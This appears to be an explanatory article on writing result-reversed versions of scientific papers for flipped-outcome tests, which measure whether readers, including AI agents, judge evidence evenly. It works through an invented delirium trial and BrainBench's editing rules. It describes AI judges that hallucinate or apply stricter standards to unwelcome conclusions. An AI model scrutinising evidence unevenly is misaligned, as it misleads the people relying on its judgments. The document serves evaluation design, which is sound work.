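# Keeping a scientific paper coherent after its result has been reversed

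## What a reversed paper is and what it is for

A reversed paper is a scientific paper rewritten to report the opposite of its real result. If the real study found that a drug prevented an illness, the reversed paper reports that the drug caused it, in the same number of patients and with the same methods. Researchers make such papers to find out whether a reader judges evidence evenly. They show the reader the original version, which has the real result, and, in a separate session, the reversed version, then compare how strictly the reader judges each. This comparison is called a flipped-outcome test.

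The reader can be a person or an AI agent, meaning a language model that works through a task in several steps with tools such as search or code. Michael Mahoney ran an experiment of this kind on journal referees in 1977. Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, gave AI agents matched medical datasets, some with a harmful effect and some with none.

Writing a good reversed version is hard because a study's result shapes the wording of its abstract, captions, discussion of earlier work and much else. Any passage, number, caption or citation that depends on which way the result came out is dependent text, and the writer has to find all of it.

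### Uneven standards, and why one paper cannot show them

A reader has uneven evidential standards if they judge evidence for an unwelcome or unexpected conclusion more harshly than equally good evidence for its opposite. Someone who likes a finding may think 400 patients is a decent sample, while someone who dislikes it may think 400 is too few. The habit is hard to catch because both opinions are defensible.

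*Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) studies confirmation bias in AI agents that act as judges. It compares a judge's verdicts with and without a cue that could sway them, and sorts the cases in which the verdict changed for the worse. Some judges hallucinated, asserting facts that their own observations did not support. Others had the decisive evidence but reinterpreted it, or applied a stricter reading of a criterion that really was part of the task. Fact-checking will catch the hallucination but not the stricter reading, because every fact in that judgment may be correct.

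Scrutiny can be uneven even when the verdicts are the same. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a benchmark for discrimination by AI agents, includes a measure of how often an agent asks for more information before deciding the same case for people from different groups. An agent could approve everyone but require more evidence from some of them. Similarly, a reviewer can accept two scientific papers after checking the statistics of only one.

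Suppose an agent reviews a single trial and lists six flaws. The trial may have six flaws, the agent may be severe with every trial, or it may have looked for flaws because the conclusion was unwelcome. The review would be the same in all three cases. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026), a proposal for evaluating AI systems that do research, makes the same point about a related question, whether an agent's answer came from the data. That depends on what the agent would have answered if the data had been different, and no single run can establish it.

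A second version supplies the missing comparison. A flaw in the methods is present in both versions, so a fair reader should object to it in both, and a severe reader will be equally severe about each. If the objections pile up on only one version, and the two differ only in their result, then the result is the remaining explanation once chance has been ruled out. An agent may list six flaws on one run and four on the next, so researchers need many runs on each version. *AgentFairBench* addresses the same problem by comparing differences in scores with a noise floor, the spread to expect from random variation alone.

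Several other tests alter evidence and watch the reader, and it is easy to mistake them for this one. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* the evaluators edit the data behind a question. Under one kind of edit the agent's answer should stay put, under another it should change or the agent should flag a problem, and under a third it should move to a particular new answer. *Characterize Then Distill* (2026) describes an "evidence-flip test" for models that assign diagnosis codes to patients' notes. The flip rewrites the evidence in a note that supports code A so that it supports a rival code B. An answer scores +1 for A alone, −1 for B alone and 0 otherwise, and the model's sensitivity on that case is

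D = (average score on the original note − average score on the flipped note) / 2.

A model that follows the note every time gets D = 1, and one that answers A whatever the note contains gets 0, so a large change indicates success. In a flipped-outcome test, the reader's account of what the study found should also change, but the researchers measure the reader's strictness, which should stay the same. An agent could score 1 on the diagnosis notes and still examine unwelcome papers twice as hard as welcome ones.

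A reader's prior beliefs can reasonably make one version of a paper more convincing than the other. Someone with good grounds for thinking a supplement harmless, for example, should need a lot of evidence before accepting that it causes confusion in surgical patients. It is much harder to justify calling the randomisation sound in one version and doubtful in the other when both describe it in the same words. A test of even-handedness should therefore have separate questions about the quality of the methods and whether the reader now believes the conclusion.

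In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the character and values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, the company asks for calibrated uncertainty based on evidence and sound reasoning. It also describes honesty as partly a matter of "continually tracking the truth and refusing to deceive yourself". Neither passage explicitly requires equal scrutiny of convenient and inconvenient conclusions, but an agent that looked for flaws only in the inconvenient ones would have trouble living up to either. Whether a model does live up to them has to be tested, and Anthropic cautions in the preface to Askell and Carlsmith's web edition that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document's ideals.

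### The invented trial

The rest of the subject is easier to follow with a paper to work on. The one below is invented, and so are the two earlier studies it cites. It concerns delirium, a sudden state of confusion that can follow an operation. Half of the patients took a sleep supplement and half took a placebo, a dummy pill. These are the parts of the original version that matter:

> **Abstract.** Delirium often follows major surgery, and poor sleep may be one cause. In a randomised trial, 200 surgical patients took a sleep supplement and 200 took placebo. Delirium developed in 40 patients on the supplement and 60 on placebo (odds ratio 0.58, 95% interval 0.37 to 0.92). The supplement is a promising way to prevent delirium after surgery. **Figure 1.** Share of patients still free of delirium on each day after surgery. The share is higher in the supplement group from the second day onwards.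 **Discussion.** The supplement probably worked by improving sleep. Better sleep lowers inflammation, which can disturb the brain after an operation. The result agrees with Study A, in which patients who slept well had less delirium, and with Study B, in which the same supplement reduced delirium in intensive care. **Conclusion.** These findings suggest that the supplement may protect surgical patients from delirium, although larger trials should confirm the benefit.

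In the supplement group, 40 patients developed delirium and 160 did not, so the odds were 40/160, or 0.25. In the placebo group they were 60/140, or about 0.43. Dividing 0.25 by 0.43 gives the odds ratio, 0.58. A value of 1 would mean no difference between the groups, and a value below 1 favours the supplement. The 95% interval gives the range of odds ratios reasonably compatible with the data. Its upper end here is 0.92, only slightly below 1, so the invented trial narrowly counts as a positive result by the usual convention.

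The discussion contains a mechanism, which is a causal explanation for the paper's result. Here, the supplement affects sleep, sleep affects inflammation, and inflammation affects the brain. The conclusion contains the hedges "suggest" and "may". Hedges are words or phrases that lower the confidence of a claim.

### Four changes that are easy to confuse

"Reversing" a result can mean several things, some of which take the writer more work than others. The table applies four changes to the invented trial.

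| Version | Delirium on supplement | Delirium on placebo | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 of 200 | 60 of 200 | 0.58 (0.37 to 0.92) |
| Direction reversed | 60 of 200 | 40 of 200 | 1.71 (1.08 to 2.72) |
| Effect turned into no effect | 50 of 200 | 50 of 200 | 1.00 (0.64 to 1.57) |
| Roles of the groups exchanged | 60 of 200 | 40 of 200 | 1.71 (1.08 to 2.72) |
| Only the size changed | 20 of 200 | 60 of 200 | 0.26 (0.15 to 0.45) |

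Reversing a result changes the direction of the effect but leaves the comparison the same. The supplement group still took the supplement, and its members have the same ages and dropout rate, but they now have more delirium instead of less. The evidence is as strong as before, because the interval is now above 1 by the same proportion as it was below 1. The strength needs to match because the definition of uneven standards refers to *equally good* evidence for opposite conclusions.

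Changing a result from an effect to no effect produces a different sort of paper. With 50 cases in each group, the interval runs from 0.64 to 1.57, which is compatible with both a worthwhile benefit and real harm. An honest write-up would report no clear difference, which is a weaker claim than that the supplement does nothing. A reader may fairly ask whether 400 patients were enough to detect an effect, a question that matters less when the trial has detected one. Because the two versions deserve somewhat different criticisms, a difference in how strictly they are judged is harder to interpret.

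Exchanging the roles of the two groups gets confused with reversing the direction because both give the same four counts. But to exchange the roles, the writer swaps the labels throughout the paper, so everything it reported about the supplement patients, including their ages, side effects and sleep, now describes the placebo patients. This can work well when the trial compares two rival drugs, but in the invented trial it produces a paper in which a placebo improves sleep and lowers inflammation.

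Changing only the size of the effect leaves the supplement beneficial. "Fewer" is still true with 20 cases against 60, there is still a benefit for the mechanism to explain, and Studies A and B still agree. But a reader who hoped the supplement would work will be content with both versions, so comparing them is a weak test of even-handedness. A writer can also turn a change of size into another kind of change without noticing. At 50 cases against 60, the odds ratio is 0.78, with an interval from 0.50 to 1.21, and most readers would take that to mean no clear effect.

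Changing the size of the effect preserves the most text, because the writer only needs to correct the numbers and perhaps the tone. Reversing the direction leaves the research question and methods usable word for word, along with most of the background, but spoils much of what comes after. Changing the effect to no effect preserves about the same early parts, but the discussion then needs a different kind of argument because there is no longer an effect to explain. Exchanging the roles of the two groups leaves most of a paper usable only if the groups were interchangeable to begin with. For a flipped-outcome test, reversing the direction is worth the extra rewriting, and "reversed version" here means a paper with its direction reversed.

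### What happens when only the result changes

The quickest way to reverse the invented trial would be to replace the one sentence that reports the result. The end of the abstract then reads:

> More patients developed delirium on the supplement than on placebo (60 against 40; odds ratio 1.71, 95% interval 1.08 to 2.72). The supplement is a promising way to prevent delirium after surgery.

The next sentence contradicts the reversed result by calling the supplement a promising way to prevent delirium, although the supplement group had one and a half times as many cases as the placebo group. The figure caption is also wrong, because it still gives the supplement group the larger share of patients free of delirium, and with these counts its share must be smaller.

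In the discussion, "The supplement probably worked" is now wrong. The sentence about inflammation could stand as general biology, but it leads to a claim of protection, and the trial found harm. The descriptions of Studies A and B are as accurate as before, but the claim that the new result "agrees with" them is now false, because Study B found that the same supplement reduced delirium. The conclusion then suggests that the supplement may protect patients and calls for larger trials to "confirm the benefit". Its cautious wording does not correct the error, because it still suggests a benefit when the trial found harm.

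Each of these passages is a leftover, meaning dependent text in the reversed version that still fits the original result. Leftovers are one kind of giveaway, a feature that lets a reader tell the reversed version from the original. Every part of this draft contains leftovers, and a reader can find them without knowing anything about delirium.

If a reviewer marks this version down for contradicting itself, the extra criticism is deserved and cannot count as evidence of bias.

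## Which parts of a paper depend on its result

The one-sentence reversal of the invented trial failed because the writer left unchanged a lot of text that depended on the result. A writer can find most of this text by asking whether the authors could have written each passage before they saw the data, and whether they would still have had a reason to include it if the result had gone the other way.

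The description of who took the supplement passes both checks, while the sentence "The supplement is a promising way to prevent delirium" fails both. The general biology about sleep and inflammation in the discussion passes only the first check, because the authors included it to explain a benefit.

### A map of the invented trial

A full write-up would have some parts that the extracts left out. Suppose the invented paper is titled "A sleep supplement prevents delirium after surgery" and includes a hypothesis and a calculation of how many patients the authors needed.

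| Part | Original version | Reversed version |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the supplement affect delirium after surgery? | Stays |
| Background | Delirium often follows surgery, and poor sleep may be one cause | Stays |
| Procedure | 200 patients took the supplement and 200 took placebo | Stays |
| Title | The supplement "prevents" delirium | Changes |
| Abstract | Background and methods, then the result and its promise | Changes from the third sentence on |
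| Results and captions | Fewer cases on the supplement | Change |
| Discussion | Why the supplement worked, and which studies agree | Changes |
| Conclusion | The supplement may protect patients | Changes |
| Hypothesis | The supplement will reduce delirium | Doubtful |
| Sample-size calculation | Enough patients to detect the expected benefit | Doubtful |
| Early stopping, if any | The trial ended early because the benefit was clear | Doubtful |
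| Follow-up experiments, if any | Further tests of a supplement that worked | Doubtful |

Some details pass both checks but can still reveal the real result. A trial's registration number is the same whatever the result, but an agent with a search tool can use it to look up what really happened. *Caught in the Web of Words* (2025) deals with this problem in a study of spin, which is wording that makes a result sound better than it is. It uses 30 pairs of medical abstracts, one of each pair with spin and one without, and leaves out the title, authors' names, journal, references, registration number and any trial name from both. The same deletions would suit a flipped-outcome test, as long as the writer makes them in both versions.

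### The doubtful parts

Authors normally settle on a hypothesis before the data come in, so "We expected the supplement to reduce delirium" could be true of either version. Keeping it in the reversed version, however, turns a successful prediction into a failed one. Some readers will trust the failed prediction more, since the authors had nothing to gain by reporting it, and others will suspect a mistake. Reversing the hypothesis is worse, because researchers who expected a supplement to cause delirium should not have given it to 200 surgical patients. It is safer to edit both versions so that the authors ask whether the supplement affects delirium, without predicting the answer.

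The sample-size calculation may fit the original result better than the reversed one. Suppose the authors expected delirium in 30% of the placebo group and 18% of the supplement group. They needed about 195 patients per group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and they recruited 200. In the original version, 30% of the placebo group did develop delirium. In the reversed version, 20% of the placebo group and 30% of the supplement group developed it. This is not a contradiction, because forecasts can be wrong, but an attentive reader may notice that the supplement group has exactly the rate expected on placebo and wonder whether somebody mixed up the groups.

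A sample-size calculation avoids the problem if it doesn't specify a direction. For example, 400 patients give roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 12 percentage points either way. The statistical test also has to be two-sided, so that it can detect harm as well as benefit. With a one-sided test for benefit, the reversed version could not report harm as a positive finding.

Early stopping is harder to repair. The invented trial ran to its planned size, but suppose the authors had planned for 600 patients and stopped at 400 because an interim analysis, a look at the data partway through, showed a clear benefit. The writer could make the reversed trial stop because of harm, but monitoring committees often accept weaker evidence for stopping a harmful treatment than for stopping a helpful one. The reversed trial might well have ended after 250 patients, and then every count in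 the paper would be different. Deleting the interim analysis from both versions would leave a trial that planned for 600 patients and recruited 400 for no stated reason, unless the writer changed the plan too.

### BrainBench and its editing rules

BrainBench, a benchmark described in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024), has detailed rules for this kind of editing. Each item pairs a real abstract from the *Journal of Neuroscience* with a copy that has a different result, and the test-taker has to pick the real one. Neuroscientists on the team altered 200 abstracts, and GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, altered another 100.

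Luo and colleagues wanted to know whether language models could predict the results of experiments, so they needed altered abstracts that nobody could reject by logic alone. A flipped-outcome test has the same requirement. The people who edited the abstracts had to change the main result with as few edits as possible and leave the background and methods unchanged. For example, they could reverse the direction of an effect or swap the roles of two brain regions.

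The altered abstract had to be "empirically wrong, but not logically incoherent". The one-sentence reversal of the invented trial was both.

A related rule was that no edit should be "identifiable or decodable from the rest of the abstract". The team illustrated this for GPT-4 with a sentence in which activity in the visual cortex either "increases" or "decreases" activity in the motor cortex. The next sentence begins "This decrease", which gives away the correct word. However, the example lists the two words in the wrong order. The notation GPT-4 had to use puts the original word first and the edit second, so with "increases" first, the original abstract contradicts itself and the edited one makes sense.

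Some of the other instructions cover details that a writer could easily miss. If "decline" becomes "enhancement", the "a" before it must become "an". GPT-4 also had to avoid changes that might be true. If a brain-imaging study reports activity in the hippocampus, replacing it with the striatum, another brain region, may not make the statement false, because the striatum may have been active too. Reversing a direction is safer in this respect, since the supplement group cannot have had both more and less delirium than the placebo group.

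The prompt ends with a list of eleven mistakes from GPT-4's earlier attempts. Some are poor choices of what to edit, such as the first sentence or a finding that was not significant. Six are failures of coherence. GPT-4 had missed a necessary change, made an edit that contradicted all its others, and written sentences that did not fit together or whose endings did not fit their beginnings. Luo and colleagues mentioned the conclusion twice, telling GPT-4 that "most of your edits contradict the conclusion" and that it had failed to change the conclusion's first part. Conclusions are probably easy to miss because they restate the result in new words, such as "promising" and "protect" in the invented paper, which a search for "fewer" and "lower" would not find.

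The human editors did not find it easy either. Luo and colleagues show the edits to three abstracts in their supplement. One abstract needed eight coordinated changes, nearly all simple pairs such as "lower" and "higher" or "slower" and "faster". In another, the editor swapped "chemogenetic" and "electrophysiological", which are laboratory methods, although the rules prohibited changing the methods.

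### Recognising a coherent reversal

To score the models, Luo and colleagues used perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. The model reads one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. For a text of t tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/t) × Σ log p),

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and the sum runs over the whole text. A model that gave every token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. The team calculated the perplexity of the two abstracts separately and counted the one with the lower value as the model's choice.

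Guessing would give 50%. The 15 models, which were fairly small and released in 2022 and 2023, averaged 81.4%, and 171 neuroscientists averaged 63.4%. Even the neuroscientists whose self-rated knowledge of an item's topic was in the top fifth scored only 66.2%, so they missed more than a third of the reversals.

The models evidently needed a study's own background and methods to detect that its altered result was unlikely. When Luo and colleagues gave them only the altered sentences, accuracy fell sharply. When the results were surrounded by sentences from other abstracts in the same branch of neuroscience, the models did better than with no context but worse than with the real one. Bad editing could have given some results away, since perplexity rises when a sentence is clumsy, and even the instructions to GPT-4 contain a sample answer that produces the ungrammatical phrase "enhanced in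 LTD" (LTD is a lasting weakening of the connections between neurons). But if clumsy edits had been the main clue, the models should have done about as well with only the altered sentences.

In an analysis of one model, the real abstract already had lower perplexity than the altered one at the first altered word in 71% of cases. By the end of the abstract, the figure was 83%.

Memory is another possible explanation, since a model may have seen the real abstract in training. Luo and colleagues compared each abstract's perplexity with how well an ordinary compression program could shrink it. If text is hard to compress but easy for the model to predict, the model has probably memorised it. The Gettysburg Address showed this pattern, but the BrainBench abstracts did not. This is reassuring about abstracts that appear once or twice in the training data, but less so about a famous drug trial,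 whose result may appear in hundreds of later papers.

Follow-up work supports the idea that the models had learned what results are usual in the field. In *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge*, Luo, Sun and Love (2024) trained a very small model (124 million parameters) only on neuroscience publications. It scored 63%, about the same as the experts. In *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024) trained models on the same literature with every text spelled backwards. These models did as well as models trained on normal text. The difficulty of items had an average correlation of 0.69 between models, but only 0.09 between models and people. A writer who asks colleagues whether a reversed paper looks natural will therefore learn little about whether it looks natural to an AI agent.

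The pattern also appears outside neuroscience. In *Scientific capabilities and deployment sustainability of small-scale LLMs in biological wastewater treatment*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) adapted the BrainBench prompt, including its garbled example, and applied it to 100 abstracts from March to June 2026. The language model GLM-5.1 altered the abstracts, and the researchers revised the alterations by hand. Thirty experts picked the real abstract about 77% of the time, while the two best models did so 88% to 92% of the time. The comparison is a little rough because each expert saw only a sample of the items.

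Xu and colleagues could not alter 16 of the 100 abstracts without making the change obvious to experts, even with a newer model and manual revision. They used two of these as attention checks and left out the other 14. Anyone reversing a set of papers will probably have to discard some too.

Picking the real result from a pair is much easier than predicting it. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) described 405 recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology and asked for the outcome, sometimes as a number or in free text. Models were right 14% to 26% of the time and experts about 20%. The models' confidence did not reliably indicate whether they were right, whereas on BrainBench accuracy tended to be higher when the gap in perplexity was larger.

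Spotting a reversed paper in a flipped-outcome test is harder than BrainBench because the reader does not see the two versions side by side. But it is easier than *SciPredict* in one respect, since the reader only has to find the printed result odd and does not have to produce the true one. BrainBench's 81.4% therefore does not estimate how often an agent would recognise a reversed paper on its own. Newer models are probably better at this than those in BrainBench. In *TasteVal* (2026), models that predicted the scores of machine-learning experiments closed half the gap between a simple baseline's error and the error that random variation makes unavoidable.

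In the invented trial, careful editing cannot keep the reversed result from looking surprising. According to the background, poor sleep may cause delirium, yet in the reversed version patients who took a sleep supplement had more delirium. Even if every sentence is consistent with the others, the background and procedure still make the result look odd, and both have to stay. The writer can instead choose a study whose result was hard to predict, so that neither version looks much stranger than the other.

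### Changing little and changing everything

BrainBench's editors had to change as little as possible, but also change everything that could reveal the original. These requirements conflict in a full paper, but rarely in a short abstract, where changing eight single words may be enough.

The two versions should differ only in their result, which is a reason to change little, since a rewritten discussion may be longer, vaguer or otherwise worse than the original. But any passage that still fits only the original result gives readers a fair reason to criticize the paper.

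Leftovers do more damage, so the writer should first make sure to change every passage that depends on the result. Within each passage, the writer should change only as much as is needed to make it true and natural. Changing the fewest possible words may not be enough. The invented abstract ends, "The supplement is a promising way to prevent delirium after surgery." Changing "a promising" to "an unpromising" makes this consistent with the reversed result, but the trial found 60 cases against 40, and no author would describe apparent harm so mildly. "The supplement is a possible cause of delirium after surgery" takes a few more edits and reads like something the authors would have written.

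Length limits help contain the larger edits. The paired versions in *Caught in the Web of Words* differ in length by at most 25 words, although the editors there only had to remove spin, not reverse a result. Another option is to cut back the text that depends on the result in both versions before reversing one of them. For example, the title "A sleep supplement and delirium after surgery: a randomised trial" would suit either version. Cutting too much would leave a bare list of methods and numbers, and testing agents on it would reveal little about how they read real papers.

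When long passages have to change, the writer can also reword the matching passages of the original without changing their meaning, so that both versions contain about the same amount of new prose. This takes more work and makes the original less authentic, but a difference in how strictly the two versions are judged is then less likely to come from the quality of the writing.

### When one experiment leads to another

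The hardest case is a second experiment that makes sense only because of the first one's result. Suppose the lower rate of delirium in the invented paper led to a second experiment, in which 100 new patients took a double dose to see whether it would prevent more cases. In the reversed version, this experiment would double the dose of a supplement that had just appeared to cause delirium, which no ethics committee should allow.

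A minimal edit cannot make this experiment fit the reversed result. If the writer deletes "encouraged by the lower rate", the reader will still wonder why anyone gave those patients more of the supplement. Changing the double dose to a half dose provides a slightly better reason for the experiment, which is to see whether less of the supplement does less harm. But then the two versions have different procedures, and an objection to the dose in one may not apply to the other.

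The writer could instead pretend, in both versions, that the authors planned the two doses together and tested them at the same time, so that the choice of dose no longer depends on the first result. This works if the rest of the paper allows it, but the writer has to invent a new history for the study and change the dates, recruitment figures and sample-size calculation to match.

Cutting the second experiment from both versions is usually simpler. The remaining text then needs a careful search, because the methods may still describe the double dose, the abstract may still give a total of 500 patients, and the discussion may still refer to "both experiments". The cut also removes a piece of evidence, though equally from both versions.

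Some follow-up experiments can stay. If the authors had recorded the sleep of 30 patients to find out how the supplement affected delirium, the experiment would make as much sense after a harmful result as after a helpful one. Its procedure could stay word for word, and only the reason given for it and its findings would need attention.

Many laboratory papers consist of five or six experiments, each designed in response to the one before. Reversing the first result can remove the reason for running all the others, and cutting them would leave little of the paper. BrainBench's editors could avoid most of this problem because they worked only with abstracts. A single trial with one main result is a much better choice for a flipped-outcome test that uses full papers.

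## Numbers, tables and figure captions

Even a trial with one main result usually reports it in several forms. The invented paper gives counts and an odds ratio, and a full write-up would probably add percentages, a risk difference and a p-value, then repeat some of them in a table and the discussion. When the writer reverses the counts, many of these numbers have to change, though not all in the same way, and a few should stay the same.

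### Converting the statistics

Once the writer has swapped the delirium counts between the invented trial's two groups, they can calculate the other statistics from them. *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect* (Higgins, Li and Deeks, 2023) divides the measures for comparing two groups into ratios and differences. When the result is reversed, a ratio becomes its reciprocal (1 divided by the ratio) and a difference changes sign.

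| Statistic | Original version | Reversed version |
|---|---|---|
| Delirium, supplement against placebo | 40 against 60 | 60 against 40 |
| Risk difference, percentage points | −10 (−18.4 to −1.6) | +10 (1.6 to 18.4) |
| Risk ratio | 0.67 (0.47 to 0.94) | 1.50 (1.06 to 2.13) |
| Odds ratio | 0.58 (0.37 to 0.92) | 1.71 (1.08 to 2.72) |
| Patients treated per extra patient affected | 10 to benefit (5.4 to 64) | 10 to harm (5.4 to 64) |
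| Chi-squared statistic and p-value | 5.33, p = 0.021 | 5.33, p = 0.021 |

The odds ratio inverts because the two odds change places. As Bland and Altman (2000), in *The odds ratio*, point out, the logarithm of the ratio only changes sign, here from −0.539 to 0.539. The interval also comes from the logarithm. Its standard error, which measures the uncertainty of the estimate, is

√(1/40 + 1/160 + 1/60 + 1/140) = 0.235,

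and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side. The reversed version has the same four counts in different places, so the standard error is the same. On the logarithmic scale the interval runs from −0.999 to −0.079 in the original and from 0.079 to 0.999 in the reversed version. Converting back gives 0.37 to 0.92 and 1.08 to 2.72.

The ends of the interval change places, since the new lower end, 1.08, comes from the old upper end, 0.92. A writer who inverts each number in place will print "2.72 to 1.08". Inverting rounded figures causes smaller errors. For example, inverting 0.58 gives 1.72 instead of 1.71, and the interval becomes 1.09 to 2.70 instead of 1.08 to 2.72. It is better to recalculate everything from the counts.

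The p-value stays because the usual test squares the difference between the groups. For the original counts,

χ² = 400 × (40 × 140 − 160 × 60)² / (200 × 200 × 100 × 300) = 5.33.

The bracket equals −4,000 in the original and +4,000 in the reversed version, so its square is the same in both. A one-sided p-value for benefit would change from 0.010 to 0.990.

A writer can also reverse a result twice by accident. Bland and Altman note that switching either the rows or the columns of a two-by-two table inverts the odds ratio, while switching both leaves it unchanged. If the writer exchanges the counts and then swaps the column headings, the supplement is beneficial again. An odds ratio above 1 can also indicate benefit. Figure 1 in the invented paper shows patients who stayed free of delirium, and the odds ratio for staying free is 1.71 in the original version.

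Percentage changes are harder to reverse because they depend on the starting point. In the original, the risk of delirium was 20% with the supplement and 30% without it, so the supplement "reduced delirium by a third". In the reversed version, the two risks are swapped. The 10-point difference is half of the 20% starting risk, so the supplement "raised delirium by half". If it had raised delirium by a third, the supplement group would have had about 53 cases, not 60. The same reversal turns odds 42% lower into odds 71% higher.

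Cole and Altman (2017), in *What is a percentage difference?*, illustrate the problem with a married couple who were 188 cm and 94 cm tall. The husband was 100% taller than his wife, but she was 50% shorter than him. Their companion note, *Percentage differences, symmetry, and natural logarithms* (2017), proposes taking the difference between the natural logarithms of the two values and multiplying it by 100. The invented trial's risks then differ by 40.5% in either direction. However, readers of medical papers would find "40.5%" odd, and the writer would have to use it in both versions. Giving the two risks, or the difference of 10 percentage points, is simpler.

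The number needed to treat is the number of patients who must receive a treatment for one more of them to benefit. It is 1 divided by the risk difference, so 1/0.10 = 10 in the original. In the reversed version it is still 10, but now for one more patient to be harmed. Altman (1998), in *Confidence intervals for the number needed to treat*, proposed the abbreviations NNTB (benefit) and NNTH (harm). A search for wrong numbers will miss this change because the 10 is still correct and only the label must change from NNTB to NNTH.

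The sign of a risk reduction is easy to confuse. Altman's article defines the risk reduction for an unwelcome event as the new treatment's rate minus the standard treatment's. By that definition, the helpful supplement has a risk reduction of −10 points, which makes it look harmful.

Secondary outcomes without a clear effect need extra care. Altman gives the example of a risk reduction of 10% with an interval from −5% to 25%, which he writes as NNTB 10 (NNTH 20 to ∞ to NNTB 4). The interval includes infinity because a treatment with no effect would benefit no one, however many patients received it. Reversing this example means changing all three abbreviations. The writer should also calculate intervals by the same method as the original paper. The table above uses the conventional method, but *Strengths and pitfalls of NNT and NNH in early breast cancer* prefers another because conventional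 intervals are often too narrow.

To avoid giving the supplement group exactly the rate expected on placebo, the writer could leave the placebo group at 60 cases and give the supplement group 85, instead of exchanging the counts. The odds ratio is then 1.72, almost the same as before. But the interval narrows to 1.14 to 2.60, the p-value falls to 0.009, and the number needed to harm becomes 8. The reversed version would have stronger evidence than the original, so exchanging the counts is usually the better choice.

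### Exchanging the labels or only the outcome

Exchanging the labels "supplement" and "placebo" throughout the results gives the same delirium counts as exchanging only the outcome. Other results in a full paper would show which exchange had been made. The results below are also invented, and the supplement group comes first in each pair.

| Result | Original | Labels exchanged | Only delirium exchanged |
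|---|---|---|---|
| Delirium | 40 / 60 | 60 / 40 | 60 / 40 |
| Mean age, years | 72 / 70 | 70 / 72 | 72 / 70 |
| Left the trial early | 14 / 6 | 6 / 14 | 14 / 6 |
| Drowsy in the daytime | 30 / 12 | 12 / 30 | 30 / 12 |
| Mean days in hospital | 7.1 / 7.9 | 7.9 / 7.1 | 7.1 / 7.9 |

Swapping the labels keeps each group of patients intact, so the group with more delirium still has the longer hospital stay, as one would expect. But drowsiness now appears as a side effect of the placebo, and any blood levels of the supplement appear in the placebo group.

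Swapping only the delirium figures leaves drowsiness in the correct group but makes the lengths of hospital stay implausible. Delirium tends to keep people in hospital, yet the group with 60 cases now goes home sooner. The writer therefore also has to swap the figures for the consequences of delirium, including length of stay and any deaths or transfers to intensive care that the authors attributed to it. The figures for age stay in place because the authors recorded them before anyone took a pill, and those for drowsiness stay because the supplement causes it directly. Dropouts are harder to classify, because their figures have to be swapped if patients left because of delirium but can stay if they left because of drowsiness.

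Exchanging the outcome also complicates adjusted results. Many trials report an odds ratio adjusted for age, which estimates the ratio if both groups had been equally old. If being two years older multiplies the odds of delirium by 1.1, the adjusted ratio in the original is roughly 0.58/1.1, or 0.53. Exchanging the labels turns this into its reciprocal, 1.89. If only the outcome is exchanged, the supplement patients are still older, so their age explains some of their extra delirium and the adjusted ratio is only about 1.71/1.1, or 1.56. The writer cannot calculate the exact ratio without the patients' data. Reporting only unadjusted ratios in both versions avoids the problem.

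Simply exchanging the case counts works in the invented trial because both groups have 200 patients. If the analysis had excluded the dropouts, there would be 186 supplement patients and 194 placebo patients. The original odds ratio would be 0.61, so an equally strong reversed result would have the reciprocal, 1.63. But exchanging the counts gives 60 cases among 186 supplement patients and 40 among 194 placebo patients, for an odds ratio of 1.83, which is a stronger result than the original. Using 58 and 42 cases gives 1.64, which is close enough for most purposes.

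A dose-response result, in which the effect grows with the dose, cannot be reversed by exchanging the labels, because a placebo has no dose. Exchanging the outcome can work, but the new total does not determine how many cases belong to each dose. Suppose half of the supplement patients took a low dose and half a high dose, with delirium in 24 and 16 of them. The risks were 30% on placebo, 24% on the low dose and 16% on the high dose. If the writer multiplies both counts by 1.5 to reach 60 cases, the high dose appears safer than the low one (24% against 36%), although the placebo is safer than both. It is better to reverse each dose's difference from placebo, which gives 20% on placebo, 26% on the low dose and 34% on the high dose. The supplement group still has 60 cases, and the risk now rises with the dose.

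Subgroups have to add up to the new totals. Suppose the benefit was mostly in patients over 75. In groups of 100, there were 20 cases on the supplement and 38 on placebo among older patients, and 20 and 22 among younger ones. If the writer changes only the totals, the subgroups still add up to 40 and 60. Exchanging the counts within each age group fixes the sums, and the text can now say that older patients suffered the most harm. But older and younger placebo patients then have the same risk, 20%, which a geriatrician might find suspicious because age is a well-known risk factor for delirium. Exchanging the labels has the same drawback. The writer could move a few cases between the age groups, or cut the subgroup analysis from both versions.

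### Figures and their captions

Figure 1 shows the share of patients free of delirium. Both curves start at 100%. In the original, the supplement curve ends at 80% and the placebo curve at 70%.

The quickest way to reverse the figure is to swap the two names in the legend, which is how Michael Mahoney reversed the graph in his 1977 experiment. This works here because the curves show only delirium. But if the supplement group is blue in every other figure, it should stay blue in this one, so the curves have to be swapped instead of the names. If the legend lists the groups in the order of their curves from top to bottom, that order changes as well. Many graphs of this kind also have a row underneath showing how many patients were still under observation each day, and these numbers have to match the new curves.

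The vertical axis can stay, since it still shows the share of patients free of delirium. If the writer relabels it "patients with delirium" without redrawing the curves, both groups will seem to start with everyone delirious. An arrow pointing to "benefit" cannot stay, but asterisks that mark statistically significant days can if the writer has swapped the counts for each day.

On a graph of odds ratios with an ordinary axis, the reversed interval (1.08 to 2.72) is about three times as wide as the original (0.37 to 0.92). This makes the reversed result look less certain, and an axis that stops at 2 will cut it off. On a logarithmic axis, which Bland and Altman note is common for odds ratios, the intervals have equal widths and are mirror images around 1. Altman mentions that such graphs usually show benefit on the left. The writer should move the result to the right but leave the labels "favours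 supplement" and "favours placebo" where they are, because swapping them as well would turn the apparent harm back into a benefit.

Only one word in the caption needs to change, from "higher" to "lower". Sentences elsewhere in the paper are easier to miss because they may not mention delirium. The discussion might contain "the early separation in Figure 1" (which can stay), "the upper curve" (which is now the placebo group's) or "the advantage visible by day four" (which must be removed). Alternative text, which describes an image for people who cannot see it, needs the same attention even though it isn't printed.

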